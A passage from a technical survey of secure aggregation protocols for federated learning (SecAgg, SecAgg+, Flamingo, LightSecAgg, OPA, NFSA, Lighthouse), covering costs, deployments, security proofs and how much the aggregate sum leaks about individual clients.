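| Keys and shares, sent and received | 0.23 MB |

Most of the increase comes from the larger size of masked entries rather than from secret sharing. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take 26 bits, and a masked entry can fall anywhere in that range, so it needs 26 bits too. Keys and shares make up more of the total in rounds with more clients. With 16,384 clients and the same update size, the factor rises to 3.62, and keys and shares are nearly half of the total. If the update also has 16 times as many entries, the factor falls to 1.98.

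Computing time depends mainly on dropouts. Bonawitz and colleagues tested a prototype with 100,000 entries per update, on one processor thread and without network delays. They assumed the kind of dropout that takes the most computing time to handle, in which clients disappear after distributing their shares but before uploading their updates. The last column follows from the protocol's rules.

| Clients | Dropouts | Server time | Masks the server regenerates |
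|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 2.0 s | 500 |
| 500 | 10% | 62.2 s | 22,950 |
| 500 | 30% | 143.4 s | 52,850 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4.9 s | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 180.9 s | 90,900 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 413.8 s | 210,700 |

To remove the masking, the server generates one personal mask for each client that uploads and, for each client that drops out, one pairwise mask for every remaining client. With 500 clients and 10% dropouts, that makes 450 personal masks and 50 × 450 = 22,500 pairwise masks. Almost all the time goes to generating masks, and almost none to recovering the Shamir secrets.

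These times are less of a problem than they seem, because the server can regenerate the masks on many processors at once and the phones can disconnect as soon as they have sent their shares. A client's computation took 0.85 seconds with 500 clients and 1.7 seconds with 1,000, and changed little when other clients dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the protocol between distant data centres, where fewer than 1% of clients dropped out. The server took an average of 15 seconds for 500 clients and 28 seconds for 1,000, including time spent waiting for messages.

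### SecAgg+: masks with a few neighbours

In SecAgg, every client makes a mask with every other client, so each client's work grows with the number of clients in the round. SecAgg+, introduced in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020), reduces this work. Each client makes masks with only k others, its *neighbours*, and gives shares of its secrets only to them. The number of neighbours can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clients.

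As in SHARD, the links have to connect all the honest clients, even when other clients drop out or collude. Otherwise, the masks within a separate cluster would cancel and reveal its partial sum. A client's neighbours also hold all the shares of its secrets, so if too many of them collude, they could recover both its key and its personal seed. SecAgg+ chooses neighbours at random, which makes both failures very unlikely if k is large enough.

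Bell and colleagues calculate that, against a curious server, SecAgg+ can handle a billion clients with the same workload per client as SecAgg with a thousand. They also consider a stronger attacker, who controls the server and some of the clients but is not fully malicious. Against this attacker, in a round of 10,000 clients with 5% corrupt and 5% dropping out, each client needs to communicate with only 3% of the others. Its update is certain to be summed with at least 5,000 others.

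The server saves even more work if each client shares masks with only some of the others. With 300 neighbours per client, the server would have to regenerate at most 150,000 pairwise masks for the 500 dropouts in that round, compared with 4.75 million if every client shared a mask with every other client.

### Flamingo: many rounds with one setup

Training a model takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and both SecAgg and SecAgg+ need new keys and shares for each round. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods et al., 2023) shows why clients cannot simply keep the old ones. Suppose a client drops out in round 1 and returns in round 2. The server recovered the client's key in round 1 and may recover its personal seed in round 2. If the client still uses the same key, the server can remove both masks and read the update.

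In Flamingo, each pair of neighbouring clients computes a long-term secret from public keys in a directory. In every round, they combine this secret with the round number to get a new seed. A seed from one round reveals nothing about the seeds of other rounds. Clients also use the same random number to work out who their neighbours are, without the server's help.

A small group of clients, the *decryptors*, handles dropouts. In a one-time setup, they jointly create a public key whose secret key exists only as Shamir shares among them.

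1. Every participating client encrypts that round's pairwise seeds with the decryptors' public key. It sends them to the server together with its masked update and encrypted shares of its personal seed, all in one message.
2. The decryptors agree on which clients have dropped out.
3. For each dropout, the server takes the encrypted seeds from the neighbours' messages, and the decryptors help to decrypt them. For every other client, they supply shares of the personal seed.

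To decrypt a seed, each decryptor raises a number from the encrypted message to the power of its share of the secret key. The server combines the results, using the usual interpolation coefficients as exponents. This lets it decrypt that one seed without learning the secret key, so the key remains safe for later rounds. From time to time, the decryptors pass their role to other clients and change the shares so that an attacker cannot combine old shares with new ones.

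Ma and colleagues compared Flamingo with the version of SecAgg+ that protects against malicious servers. For each sum, SecAgg+ needs six exchanges between the server and most of the clients. Flamingo needs three, and the last two involve only the decryptors. In a simulated network with 1,000 clients, Flamingo computed ten sums three times as fast, including its setup. Training a small neural network to recognise handwritten characters, with 128 clients per round, took about 40 minutes with Flamingo instead of 3.5 hours with SecAgg+, and reached the same accuracy.

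Flamingo saves time only because its server spends less time waiting. For one sum over 1,000 clients, the server computed for longer, about 2.5 seconds compared with 1.4. But the simulated server waited up to 10 seconds for messages at each step, so skipping a step saved far more time than the extra computation took. The time saved in practice depends on how quickly real devices respond.

Google researchers Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) question in *Willow* whether Flamingo suits phones. They point out that it needs a directory of all clients' keys and must fix each round's participants in advance, many of whom then have to be online at the right time. In their setting, a phone contacts the server whenever it is idle and has data to contribute. Without a fixed list, clients have to wait until enough others have arrived before they can agree on masks. If 10 clients arrive per second,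 gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first ones may have left by then. The researchers consider this wait inherent in pairwise masks.

### Where SecAgg has run

The best-documented deployments are at Google, where most of SecAgg's inventors worked. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, describe its use in Google's phone keyboard. They credit the sparse links of SecAgg+ with a large reduction in cost. By June 2023, they had trained several kinds of model with secure aggregation:

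- A model with about 1,000 parameters that decides when to correct individual keystrokes. Google had launched it for English, with no loss of quality.
- A model with about 1.3 million parameters that decides when to autocorrect.
- Language models with about 3 million parameters. The first to reach users predicts the next word in US English and launched that month.

The language model also used *differential privacy*, which adds calibrated noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. It predicted words as well as its predecessor, which Google had trained with differential privacy alone. At the time, Google turned on secure aggregation only for particular training jobs. It had prioritized differential privacy for language models because anyone with the app can probe a finished model, while few people can access the server.

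SecAgg+ has also helped train Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which words a user means to select. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists it alongside the keyboard's language models and explains why rounds in which many devices must act together are hard to run. The server has to keep devices waiting while it gathers enough of them, and waiting devices are more likely to drop out. A round can also fail at any time limit or minimum number of clients even though nothing is broken, which makes real faults hard to find.

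Google also used secure aggregation to find words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a system in which each phone writes its unknown words into a table and SecAgg adds up the tables. The server can read every word in the combined table, including a username or card number that only one person typed. For stronger privacy, Sun and Sun developed a method in which phones add noise before sending anything, and began experiments with secure hardware.

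Secure hardware, an isolated part of a server's processor, has since taken over some of this work. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues argue that cryptographic aggregation scales poorly and is open to attacks with fake clients. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* acknowledges that users also had no way to inspect how Google aggregated their data. With secure hardware, a phone can check which program will process its data before uploading anything. Google first used this approach in the keyboard and later in the Pixel phones' Recorder app, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones, which relies on Intel's secure hardware.

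Developers can use SecAgg through Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Flower implements SecAgg+ and treats SecAgg as the special case in which all clients are neighbours.

Google is still developing cryptographic aggregation. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) report that the company has deployed two generations of it at scale, but that its use remained limited because devices had to stay online for several rounds. Their new protocol needs only one message per client. It runs inside secure hardware, but the encryption still protects individual data if the hardware fails. Its first use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, not to train models. Gascón and Raykova do not say whether the older protocols are still running. Google's researchers still described SecAgg+ as part of the company's training practice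 in October 2024, but Google's newer systems rely on secure hardware, one-message protocols or both.

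## Removing the masks by adding shares

In SecAgg, the server recovers a separate secret for every client and then regenerates every mask that has not cancelled, even though it needs only their total. If share-holders add up their shares of the masks before replying, the server can recover that total in one step, no matter how many clients have dropped out.

### LightSecAgg: sharing the masks themselves

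So, He and colleagues (2021), in *LightSecAgg*, give each client a single random mask, as long as its update. A round has four steps.

1. Each client draws its mask and cuts it into k pieces. It adds c random pieces and uses packed sharing to turn them all into N coded pieces, one for each client. The server passes these on in encrypted form.
2. Each client adds its mask to its update and uploads the result.
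3. The server tells the remaining clients whose uploads have arrived. Each of them adds the coded pieces it holds from those clients and sends the server the sum.
4. From any k + c of these sums, the server decodes the total mask. It subtracts this from the total of the uploads.

An example of the method from So and colleagues has three clients, one of which may drop out. Each client draws a mask $z$ and a random number $r$. It gives $r - z$ to client 1, $r + 2z$ to client 2 and $r + z$ to client 3. Suppose the clients work modulo 97, their entries are 5, 12 and 20, and client 1 drops out before uploading.

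| | Entry | Mask z | Random r | Upload | Piece held by client 2 | Piece held by client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 2 | 12 | 70 | 13 | 82 | 56 | 83 |
| Client 3 | 20 | 55 | 90 | 75 | 6 | 48 |
| Sum | 32 | 28 | 6 | 60 | 62 | 34 |

Clients 2 and 3 send the server 62 and 34. The difference, 28, is the total mask. Subtracting it from the masked sum, 60, gives 32, the sum of the two entries. The server never learns the individual masks, 70 and 55. In the same situation, a SecAgg server would have to regenerate four masks, two personal and two pairwise.

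The recovery doesn't involve client 1's mask, so the client's upload stays hidden even if it arrives late. LightSecAgg therefore doesn't need SecAgg's second mask. It tolerates any c colluding clients and any d dropouts as long as k + c + d is at most N.

The clients could also apply packed sharing to the updates themselves, as in FastSecAgg. Sharing masks instead lets them prepare and exchange the coded pieces while they train, because the masks don't depend on the data.

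LightSecAgg also works for *asynchronous* training, in which the server updates the model whenever it has collected a certain number of client updates, even if the clients started from different versions. Pairwise masks fail here because clients don't know in advance whose updates the server will add together. In LightSecAgg, clients label their coded pieces with the time and later add up the ones that match the updates the server is combining.

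### Recovery time as clients drop out

So and colleagues compared the three protocols by training an image model with 1.2 million parameters across 200 clients, up to 100 of whom could collude. The table gives the times in seconds. A whole round also includes preparation, training and uploading.

| | 10% dropouts | 30% dropouts | 50% dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightSecAgg, mask recovery | 40.9 | 40.7 | 64.5 |
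| SecAgg+, mask recovery | 379.1 | 436.7 | 495.5 |
| SecAgg, mask recovery | 911.4 | 1,499.2 | 2,087.0 |
| LightSecAgg, whole round | 145.4 | 144.7 | 300.1 |
| SecAgg+, whole round | 470.5 | 538.4 | 608.2 |
| SecAgg, whole round | 1,047.5 | 1,631.5 | 2,216.4 |

The ratios are more informative than the absolute times, because SecAgg's recovery took roughly five to seven times as long per mask entry here as in Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype. Aggregation speed also matters less when training is slow. With EfficientNet-B0, a larger image model, a whole round was only 3.3 times as fast as with SecAgg and 1.6 times as fast as with SecAgg+.

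LightSecAgg's times rise sharply at 50% dropouts because the packing factor, k, has to be much smaller. So and colleagues found that k = 40 was fastest for the two lower dropout rates. Each client then sends coded pieces that together are about five times as long as its update. If 100 of the 200 clients may collude and up to 99 may drop out, k can only be 1, so each client has to send 199 pieces, each as long as the whole update. Preparation took 191 seconds at 50% dropouts, compared with 69 seconds at the lower rates.

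LightSecAgg reduces server time but increases traffic between clients, which still grows with model size. Sharing short seeds would avoid this growth, but only with a special kind of mask.

### Masks that add up when their seeds do

A generator $G$ that expands seeds into masks is *seed-homomorphic* if

$$G(s_1 + s_2) = G(s_1) + G(s_2)$$

With such a generator, share-holders can add their Shamir shares of the seeds, and the server recovers only the sum of the seeds. The server then expands that sum to get the total mask.

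Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, combined a seed-homomorphic generator with Shamir's scheme in this way. The server recovers one seed per round, and the running time falls as more clients drop out because it has fewer uploads to process. They report speeds up to 6.37 times those of earlier protocols. They also point out that in SecAgg, malicious clients could slow the server by dropping out on purpose.

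Some generators have the property exactly. In one construction, the mask for each entry is a public number $h$ raised to the power of the seed. Multiplying two masks adds their seeds, since $h^{s_1} \cdot h^{s_2} = h^{s_1 + s_2}$. Because the masks combine by multiplication, the clients have to put their updates into exponents too. After removing the mask, the server has to solve a discrete logarithm problem to recover the exponent.

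Computing the discrete logarithm is easy only for small sums. In *MicroSecAgg*, Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues recommend their version of this approach for data such as product ratings from 1 to 5. For 32-bit values, the server needs about 65,000 steps per entry. Another type of group avoids the discrete logarithm but requires arithmetic with very large numbers. According to *NFSA*, approximate masks were almost a hundred times faster in tests of OPA than exact masks that use this second type of group.

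### Approximate masks from rounding

The approximate generators come from *lattice-based cryptography*, which relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small errors. In the simplest version, a client multiplies its seed by public numbers modulo q and rounds the results to a coarser scale.

In a toy version, q is 97 and the public multipliers are 7 for the first mask entry and 5 for the second. The generator multiplies each product by 10/97 and rounds down, so mask entries run from 0 to 9.

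| | Seed | First entry, before and after rounding | Second entry, before and after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 23 | 64, 6 | 18, 1 |
| Client 2 | 31 | 23, 2 | 58, 5 |
| Sum of the seeds | 54 | 87, 8 | 76, 7 |

Both entries add up exactly before rounding. After rounding, the first still does, since 6 + 2 = 8, but the second gives 1 + 5 = 6 instead of 7 because the two fractions that the clients dropped add up to more than one.

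Without the rounding, anyone who knew one entry of client 1's update could subtract it from the upload and divide by the public multiplier to get the seed. In the real generator, a seed is a list of numbers and each mask entry combines all of them, so attackers who know part of an update must solve a large system of equations with only approximate right-hand sides to recover the seed. *Learning with rounding* (LWR) is the assumption that no feasible computation can distinguish such rounded results from random numbers. A related assumption, *learning with errors* (LWE), replaces the rounding with small random errors.

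With N clients, the rounding error in each entry of the total mask is between 0 and N − 1. To keep this error out of the result, clients can multiply their updates by a number larger than N before masking them. At the end, the server divides by the same number and rounds, which removes the error. For 1,000 clients, the multiplication adds about 10 bits to every masked entry.

### OPA: one message per client

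OPA, which Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou presented at the CRYPTO 2025 conference, combines these masks with a committee. A round works as follows against a curious server.

1. The server sends the clients the current model and the list of committee members, whom a public source of random numbers determines.
2. Each client trains, scales its update, draws a fresh seed and adds the mask that the seed generates. It splits the seed into packed shares and encrypts one for each committee member. It sends the masked update and the encrypted shares to the server in a single message and can then go offline.
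3. The server works out which clients' messages have arrived in full and forwards their shares to the committee.
4. Each committee member decrypts its shares and checks that they belong to the current round and to the listed clients. It adds them and returns the sum.
5. Once enough sums have arrived, the server recovers the sum of the seeds and expands it into the total mask. It subtracts this mask from the total of the uploads and removes the scaling.

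A client that drops out before sending its message requires no correction, because no other client has used its seed. Each committee member sends only one message and keeps no data for later rounds, so every round can have a new committee.

The server learns the sum of the seeds, which SecAgg's server never sees. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou prove that this does not compromise security in the LWR version. If two honest clients have the seeds $s_1$ and $s_2$, knowing $s_1 + s_2$ does not make any value of $s_1$ more likely than another, because $s_2$ is uniformly random. Client 1's mask therefore still looks random to the server. The LWE version needs a stronger argument, because the server also sees the total of the clients' random errors.

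In the version for a malicious server, each client adds a second mask and also secret-shares that mask's seed, but committee members forward these shares without adding them. The server therefore has to recover one secret per client, as in SecAgg, but it generates only one extra mask for each client in the sum and never has to regenerate pairwise masks for dropouts. This version also requires that corrupt and dropped-out members together make up less than a third of the committee.

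With 1,000 clients, OPA's server computes for 0.31 seconds, which Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou say is orders of magnitude less than in other protocols. They also trained classifiers on several standard datasets, with results close to those of unprotected training.

The OPA paper compares the protocol's traffic with that of LERNA, an earlier protocol in which every client first shares a long-term key with a fixed committee of about 16,000 members. With 20,000 clients and 50,000 entries per update, each LERNA client sends about 2 GB during setup and then 0.91 MB per round. An OPA client has no setup and sends 2.36 MB per round. A LERNA client therefore sends less data in total only after more than 1,300 rounds, and only if the committee stays available throughout.

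### The price of lattice-based masks

An OPA client still sends 2.36 MB for 50,000 entries, about twelve times the 0.2 MB they would take as unprotected 32-bit numbers. Part of the difference comes from OPA's longer entries, and the rest comes from the encrypted seed shares. The entries are longer than the rounding error alone requires because clients also fill the lowest digits with random noise.

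The masks also take longer to compute. An LWR generator combines every number in the seed to produce each entry, while a standard generator needs only a few fast operations. Mehmood and colleagues criticise OPA for burdening both clients and server. In their simulation, OPA's clients computed for more than four times as long as DisAgg's.

On the other hand, OPA puts much less load on its committee than DisAgg does. This matters if the committee members are phones, and the difference grows with the size of the model because OPA's shares stay the same length.

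### NFSA: no relaying of shares

In OPA, the server still has to forward an encrypted share from every client to every committee member. *NFSA* avoids this with its two layers of sharing. Each client and each committee member first use each other's public keys to agree on a common key. They can then generate the same random number from this key and the round number, without exchanging messages.

The client subtracts this number from the committee member's Shamir share and sends the result to the server, which keeps it. The member receives no share. Once the server announces which clients are in the sum, the member generates its random numbers for those clients, adds them and sends the total.

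For example, suppose two clients' seeds give a committee member the shares 65 and 15 modulo 97, and the common random numbers are 80 and 21. The clients send the server 65 − 80, which is 82, and 15 − 21, which is 91. The server adds these to get 76. The committee member sends 80 + 21, which is 4. The server adds 4 to 76 and gets 80, the sum of the two shares, without learning either share.

With 100 users, *NFSA* reports almost a hundred times less communication for committee members than earlier methods, and about 17% less computation. Members still need every client's public key, but each key can be used for many rounds. If the committee changes every round, the new members have to download the keys each time, which would reduce the saving.

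*NFSA* also reduces the space that rounding errors take up. OPA scales every entry separately, so each one needs its own extra bits. *NFSA* first packs several entries into one large number using the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, 16 can represent the entries 2 and 5 because it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7 and 5 when divided by 11. In the same way, 59 represents 3 and 4. Adding 16 and 59 gives 75, which leaves remainders 5 and 9, the sums of the corresponding entries.

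Each packed number needs only one mask entry and one set of extra bits. With four entries per number and 1,000 clients, the extra space for rounding falls from about 10 bits per entry to 2.5. For updates with about 262,000 entries, *NFSA* reports that clients spend 51% to 75% less time computing.

These savings come with a weaker guarantee than that of OPA's malicious-server version. *NFSA* assumes that everyone, including the committee, follows the protocol, and it omits OPA's checks that clients computed their shares and masks correctly.

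### Lighthouse: constant committee traffic

*Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same bottleneck between server and committee with *batched threshold encryption*. In ordinary threshold encryption, which Flamingo uses, the holders of the key shares must help decrypt each message separately. In a batched scheme, they can help decrypt a whole set of messages with one short reply each.

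In Lighthouse, each committee member's computation and its traffic with the server stay constant regardless of the number of clients or the length of the updates. Each client sends one message, and the protocol takes two rounds, as in OPA and another recent protocol, TACITA.

With 1,024 clients, Lighthouse reduces traffic from the server to the committee by a factor of more than 100, and traffic from the committee to the server by a factor of more than 300, compared with Flamingo and Willow. An extended version lets the set of clients change between rounds with the same overhead for each client.

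This improvement would be smaller in a comparison with OPA. Against a curious server, an OPA committee member already returns a single summed share of a seed, and the share's length doesn't depend on the model or the number of clients. Lighthouse's clearest advantage over OPA is in communication from the server to the committee, because OPA's server has to forward shares from many clients.

### How little communication is possible

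*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) calculates how much data secure aggregation must exchange to remain secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It assumes curious parties and private channels between all clients. In its model, a client may miss the upload but return for the mask recovery, or upload and then miss the recovery.

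For the upload, the minimum is one message as long as the update from each participating client, which LightSecAgg already achieves. The mask recovery leaves more room for improvement. LightSecAgg fixes the packing factor in advance, so clients send the same amount whether few or many drop out. Zhu and colleagues' scheme has clients send their recovery data in small portions until the server has enough. If c clients may collude and S clients are missing during the recovery, the remaining clients together send

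$$\frac{N - S}{N - S - c}$$

times the length of one update. The table applies this to So and colleagues' setting of 200 clients, with up to 100 colluders and k = 40 for LightSecAgg.

| Clients missing during recovery | Adaptive scheme | LightSecAgg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 update lengths | 3.5 update lengths |
| 20 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 6 | Recovery fails |
| 99 | 101 | Recovery fails |

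Zhu and colleagues prove that if at least one client is missing during recovery, no scheme can use less recovery data. If none is missing, they prove this only when more clients have uploaded than may collude, and the remaining case is open.

Preparing for every possible number of dropouts takes a lot of communication, however. Before the round, each client has to send every other client random data as long as an update. With 200 clients and a million 32-bit parameters, that is almost 800 MB per client, compared with about 20 MB for LightSecAgg with k = 40. Zhu and colleagues prove that their scheme needs at most twice the minimum amount of this data, so any scheme with the same guarantees would need at least 400 MB.

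This result is a good argument for short seeds, because hundreds of megabytes per round is too much data for phones to transfer. A protocol can reduce that amount by tolerating fewer dropouts, as LightSecAgg does, or by giving up unconditional secrecy, as OPA does.

### Unconditional and computational secrecy

LightSecAgg's masks are truly random numbers, so a client's upload is consistent with every possible update. Even with unlimited computing power, the server and up to c colluding clients could not learn more than the sum. As in DisAgg, however, the server relays the pieces in encrypted form, so this guarantee holds only as long as the server cannot break the encryption.

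Masks generated from short seeds cannot be unconditionally secure, because there are far fewer possible seeds than possible updates. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep the one that produces a plausible update.

| Protocol | What hides an update from the server | What hides the shares from the server |
|---|---|---|
| LightSecAgg | A truly random mask | Encryption |
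| OPA | LWR, LWE or a related assumption | Encryption |
| *NFSA* | LWR | Key agreement and a pseudorandom generator |

In OPA, the Shamir shares remain unconditionally secure against committee members who hold too few of them. But if LWR turned out to be easy, the server could attack the masked updates directly, without any shares, even years later using uploads it had stored. This risk therefore matters more for hospitals whose records must stay confidential for decades than for the operator of a phone keyboard.

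A designer can reduce dependence on a single assumption by keeping the mask generator replaceable. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe six versions of OPA, two based on lattices and four on groups whose size is hard to compute.

*Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) offers another alternative based on *learning parity with noise*, a problem about linear equations with errors that comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. It also needs the committee only once. The server receives the sum of the clients' keys at the start, and the clients reuse those keys in later rounds with fresh public numbers.

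This works only if the same clients take part every time, so it suits a group of hospitals better than a population of phones. Willow uses threshold encryption to let participants change, but building a code-based version of that is an open problem.

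## What a curious server learns

Every protocol described so far gives the server the sum of the clients' updates. Security proofs show that the protocols hide everything else, as long as not too many parties collude. The proofs do not address how much the sum itself reveals about each client, which can be a lot.

### The exact guarantee

Bonawitz and colleagues prove the guarantee for SecAgg by simulation, the technique introduced earlier, in which an algorithm fakes everything the colluders see. Theorem 6.3 of their paper covers a curious server that pools its information with fewer than t clients. Their joint *view* consists of the colluding clients' updates, the random numbers they drew, and every message that they or the server received. To fake this view, the algorithm, called a *simulator*, needs only three inputs:

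- the colluding clients' own updates
- the sum of the other clients' updates, counting only clients whose uploads arrived
- the lists of clients that were still responding at each step

If fewer than t clients upload, the simulator does not need the sum, so an abandoned round reveals nothing about the honest clients' updates. The simulator's inputs include the participant lists because SecAgg does not hide who took part. This matters once the server can compare several rounds.

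Any number of clients colluding without the server learn nothing about other clients' updates from the protocol, because the only message that depends on a client's update goes to the server. In federated learning, though, they can usually work out the sum of the updates from the next round's model.

*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) illustrates the guarantee with an experiment on CIFAR-10 photos. An attacker looked at a single client's upload and guessed which photos were in the training data. With unprotected updates, about 60% to 70% of the photos the attacker picked were training data. With SecAgg's masked uploads, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

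### How the proof works

The proof starts from the real view and changes it in small steps until it no longer contains the honest clients' individual updates. It shows that the colluders could not notice any of these changes.

1. Honest clients encrypt the shares they send each other with keys from Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The proof replaces these with random keys. Noticing this would require breaking the key agreement.
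2. It replaces the encrypted shares that honest clients send each other with encrypted zeros. Noticing this would require breaking the encryption.
3. Some honest clients distribute shares, but their uploads do not count in the sum. The colluders hold fewer than t shares of each such client's personal seed and never receive more. The proof replaces these shares with shares of 0, which have exactly the same distribution.
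4. The same clients' personal masks become truly random vectors, which look no different from the generator's output. A random vector plus an update is still a random vector, so the proof can now delete these clients' updates.
5. For the honest clients in the sum, the proof replaces the colluders' shares of the secret mask keys with shares of 0.
6. It picks one of these clients and replaces the pairwise masks between this client and every other honest client in the sum with truly random vectors.
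7. Finally, it replaces the updates of all honest clients in the sum with random vectors that have the same total.

The fake view now depends on the honest clients' updates only through their sum, as the theorem requires.

The earlier example with the entries 5, 12 and 20 shows why the last step works. With pairwise masks of 61, 28 and 83, these entries left the server with 94, 34 and 9 modulo 100 after it removed the personal masks. Entries of 0, 0 and 37 with pairwise masks of 10, 84 and 44 would have given the same three numbers. For any three entries that add up to 37, exactly 100 combinations of masks give these numbers, but no combination does for entries with a different sum.

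Steps 3 and 5 rely on the secrecy of Shamir's scheme and hold even against unlimited computing power. The key agreement, the encryption and the mask generator are secure only against limited computing power, so the whole guarantee has the same limit. The direct protocol with several servers has a shorter proof because Benaloh's theorem already shows that the summed shares reveal nothing beyond the sum.

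### Why the colluders must number fewer than t

Shamir sharing no longer protects clients' updates once t clients collude with the server. Together, these clients hold t shares of every client's personal seed and secret mask key, which is enough to recover both. The server can then remove all the masks from each upload and read every update.

Even with fewer than t colluders, the sum may protect honest clients very little. SecAgg guarantees that at least t clients contribute to the sum, but the colluders can subtract their own updates from it. If t − 1 clients collude and many others drop out, this subtraction may leave a single honest client's update.

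Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold above two thirds of the clients if up to a third may collude with the server. With 500 clients, the threshold is 334. The round can tolerate 166 colluders and 166 dropouts, and the sum always includes at least 168 honest clients. This setting also protects against a malicious server.

### How much information the sum contains

With only two clients, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With more clients and no collusion, each update is hidden by the others, which act as noise.

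Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured how well this works using *mutual information*, the number of bits that the sum reveals about one client's update on average. For one round of FederatedSGD, they proved that this is at most

$$\frac{r}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C\,r}{(N-1)B}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and $C$ depends on how the gradients are distributed. If all updates were Gaussian, the first term would be enough, and one client's update would be a signal hidden in noise with N − 1 times its variance. The second term corrects for gradients that are not Gaussian.

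Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients. With $r = 1{,}000$, for example, the first term falls from 37 bits for 20 clients to 3.6 bits for 200. The number of parameters matters only through $r$, which grows more slowly than the model. But the proof requires all clients to draw their data from the same distribution, and its assumptions about gradients exclude many modern neural networks.

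Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments, using a neural network to measure mutual information. They divided the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections among 50 clients and varied the number of participants. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32 images, the sum revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's batch for MNIST and less than 5% for CIFAR-10.

Even these small percentages can amount to more information than one image contains. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch is about 2,200 bits. The average doesn't show whether anyone could reconstruct an image from the sum, because those bits may be concentrated in one image or spread thinly over the batch.

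Larger batches hide individual images better. With more than 20 clients, the leakage for CIFAR-10 fell from about 12% with batches of 16 to less than 1% with batches of 256. Leakage also grew in proportion to the number of rounds, which favours algorithms that need fewer rounds. To reach 85% accuracy on MNIST, FederatedSGD leaked 0.11% of a client's local data, compared with 0.058% for federated averaging.

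### Guessing which update a client sent

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) asked whether a server that knows the two updates a particular client might have sent can tell from the sum alone which one the client sent.

They tested this on the first round of federated averaging, with 60 to 90 participating clients. The server simulated 25,000 updates to learn what a typical update looks like, treated the sum of the other clients' updates as Gaussian noise, and judged which candidate fitted better. The models were very small, with 210 parameters for census records and 7,850 for handwritten digits.

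On the census data, the server could keep both kinds of error as low as 0.5%. By the standard that Ngo and colleagues cite, even 7% for both would count as no privacy. The server did even better on the digits. Going from 60 to 90 clients helped only slightly.

The size of the model explains this result. Ngo and colleagues measure the distance between the two candidates relative to the noise from the other clients. For the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart, this distance is at least

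$$2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of other clients. Each parameter gives the server another clue, while each additional client adds noise. If $d$ equals $n$, a server that balances the two kinds of error makes each at most 16% of the time. To raise this to 46%, close to a coin toss, a model with a million parameters would need at least 100 million clients in one round. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces does not help, because the clues from the pieces add up.

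The attack tests a worst case. Ngo and colleagues chose the two most distinguishable candidates from thousands of simulated updates, and a real server would rarely know that a client had sent one of two particular vectors. Their result does not show that the server can rebuild an unknown update.

This is also consistent with Elkordy and colleagues' percentages, because choosing between two candidates takes only one bit of information. A sum that reveals a tiny fraction of a client's data can therefore still be enough to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Large sums may be good enough for an operator who only wants to prevent reconstruction, but one who has to promise that nobody can tell whether a given patient took part cannot rely on them.

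More recent studies test whether particular kinds of aggregates are safe instead of assuming that they are. *DeSIA* (2025) defines a game for testing published statistics, not model updates. A defender secretly removes either a target person or someone else from the data, and an attacker tries to work out from the aggregates whether the target was removed.

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a similar test for institutions that jointly analyse immune cells. People whose data helped produce the released result tend to fit it slightly better than others, and an attacker can use this difference to infer whose data was included. The test compares how well this works with the combined result and with each institution's separate result, which a curious coordinator would see without secure aggregation.

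Secure aggregation can still make it harder to link what someone learns about the training data to its source. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a group of pharmaceutical companies that train a model together. A company could discover that one of the others had used a certain training example, but it could not tell which company had used it as long as all of them took part in every round.

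### Comparing sums across rounds

When the clients are phones, the participants change from round to round. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 contribute the entries 5, 12 and 20 in one round, and only clients 1 and 2 take part in the next. If their updates stay the same, the sums are 37 and 17, and the server can subtract them to get client 3's entry, even though secure aggregation worked correctly in both rounds.

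*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) showed that if the server picks participants at random and the clients' updates don't change, it can almost certainly work out every client's update after about as many rounds as there are clients. In practice, updates change between rounds, which adds unknowns and makes the calculation less accurate. The risk is greatest late in training, when the model has almost stopped changing.

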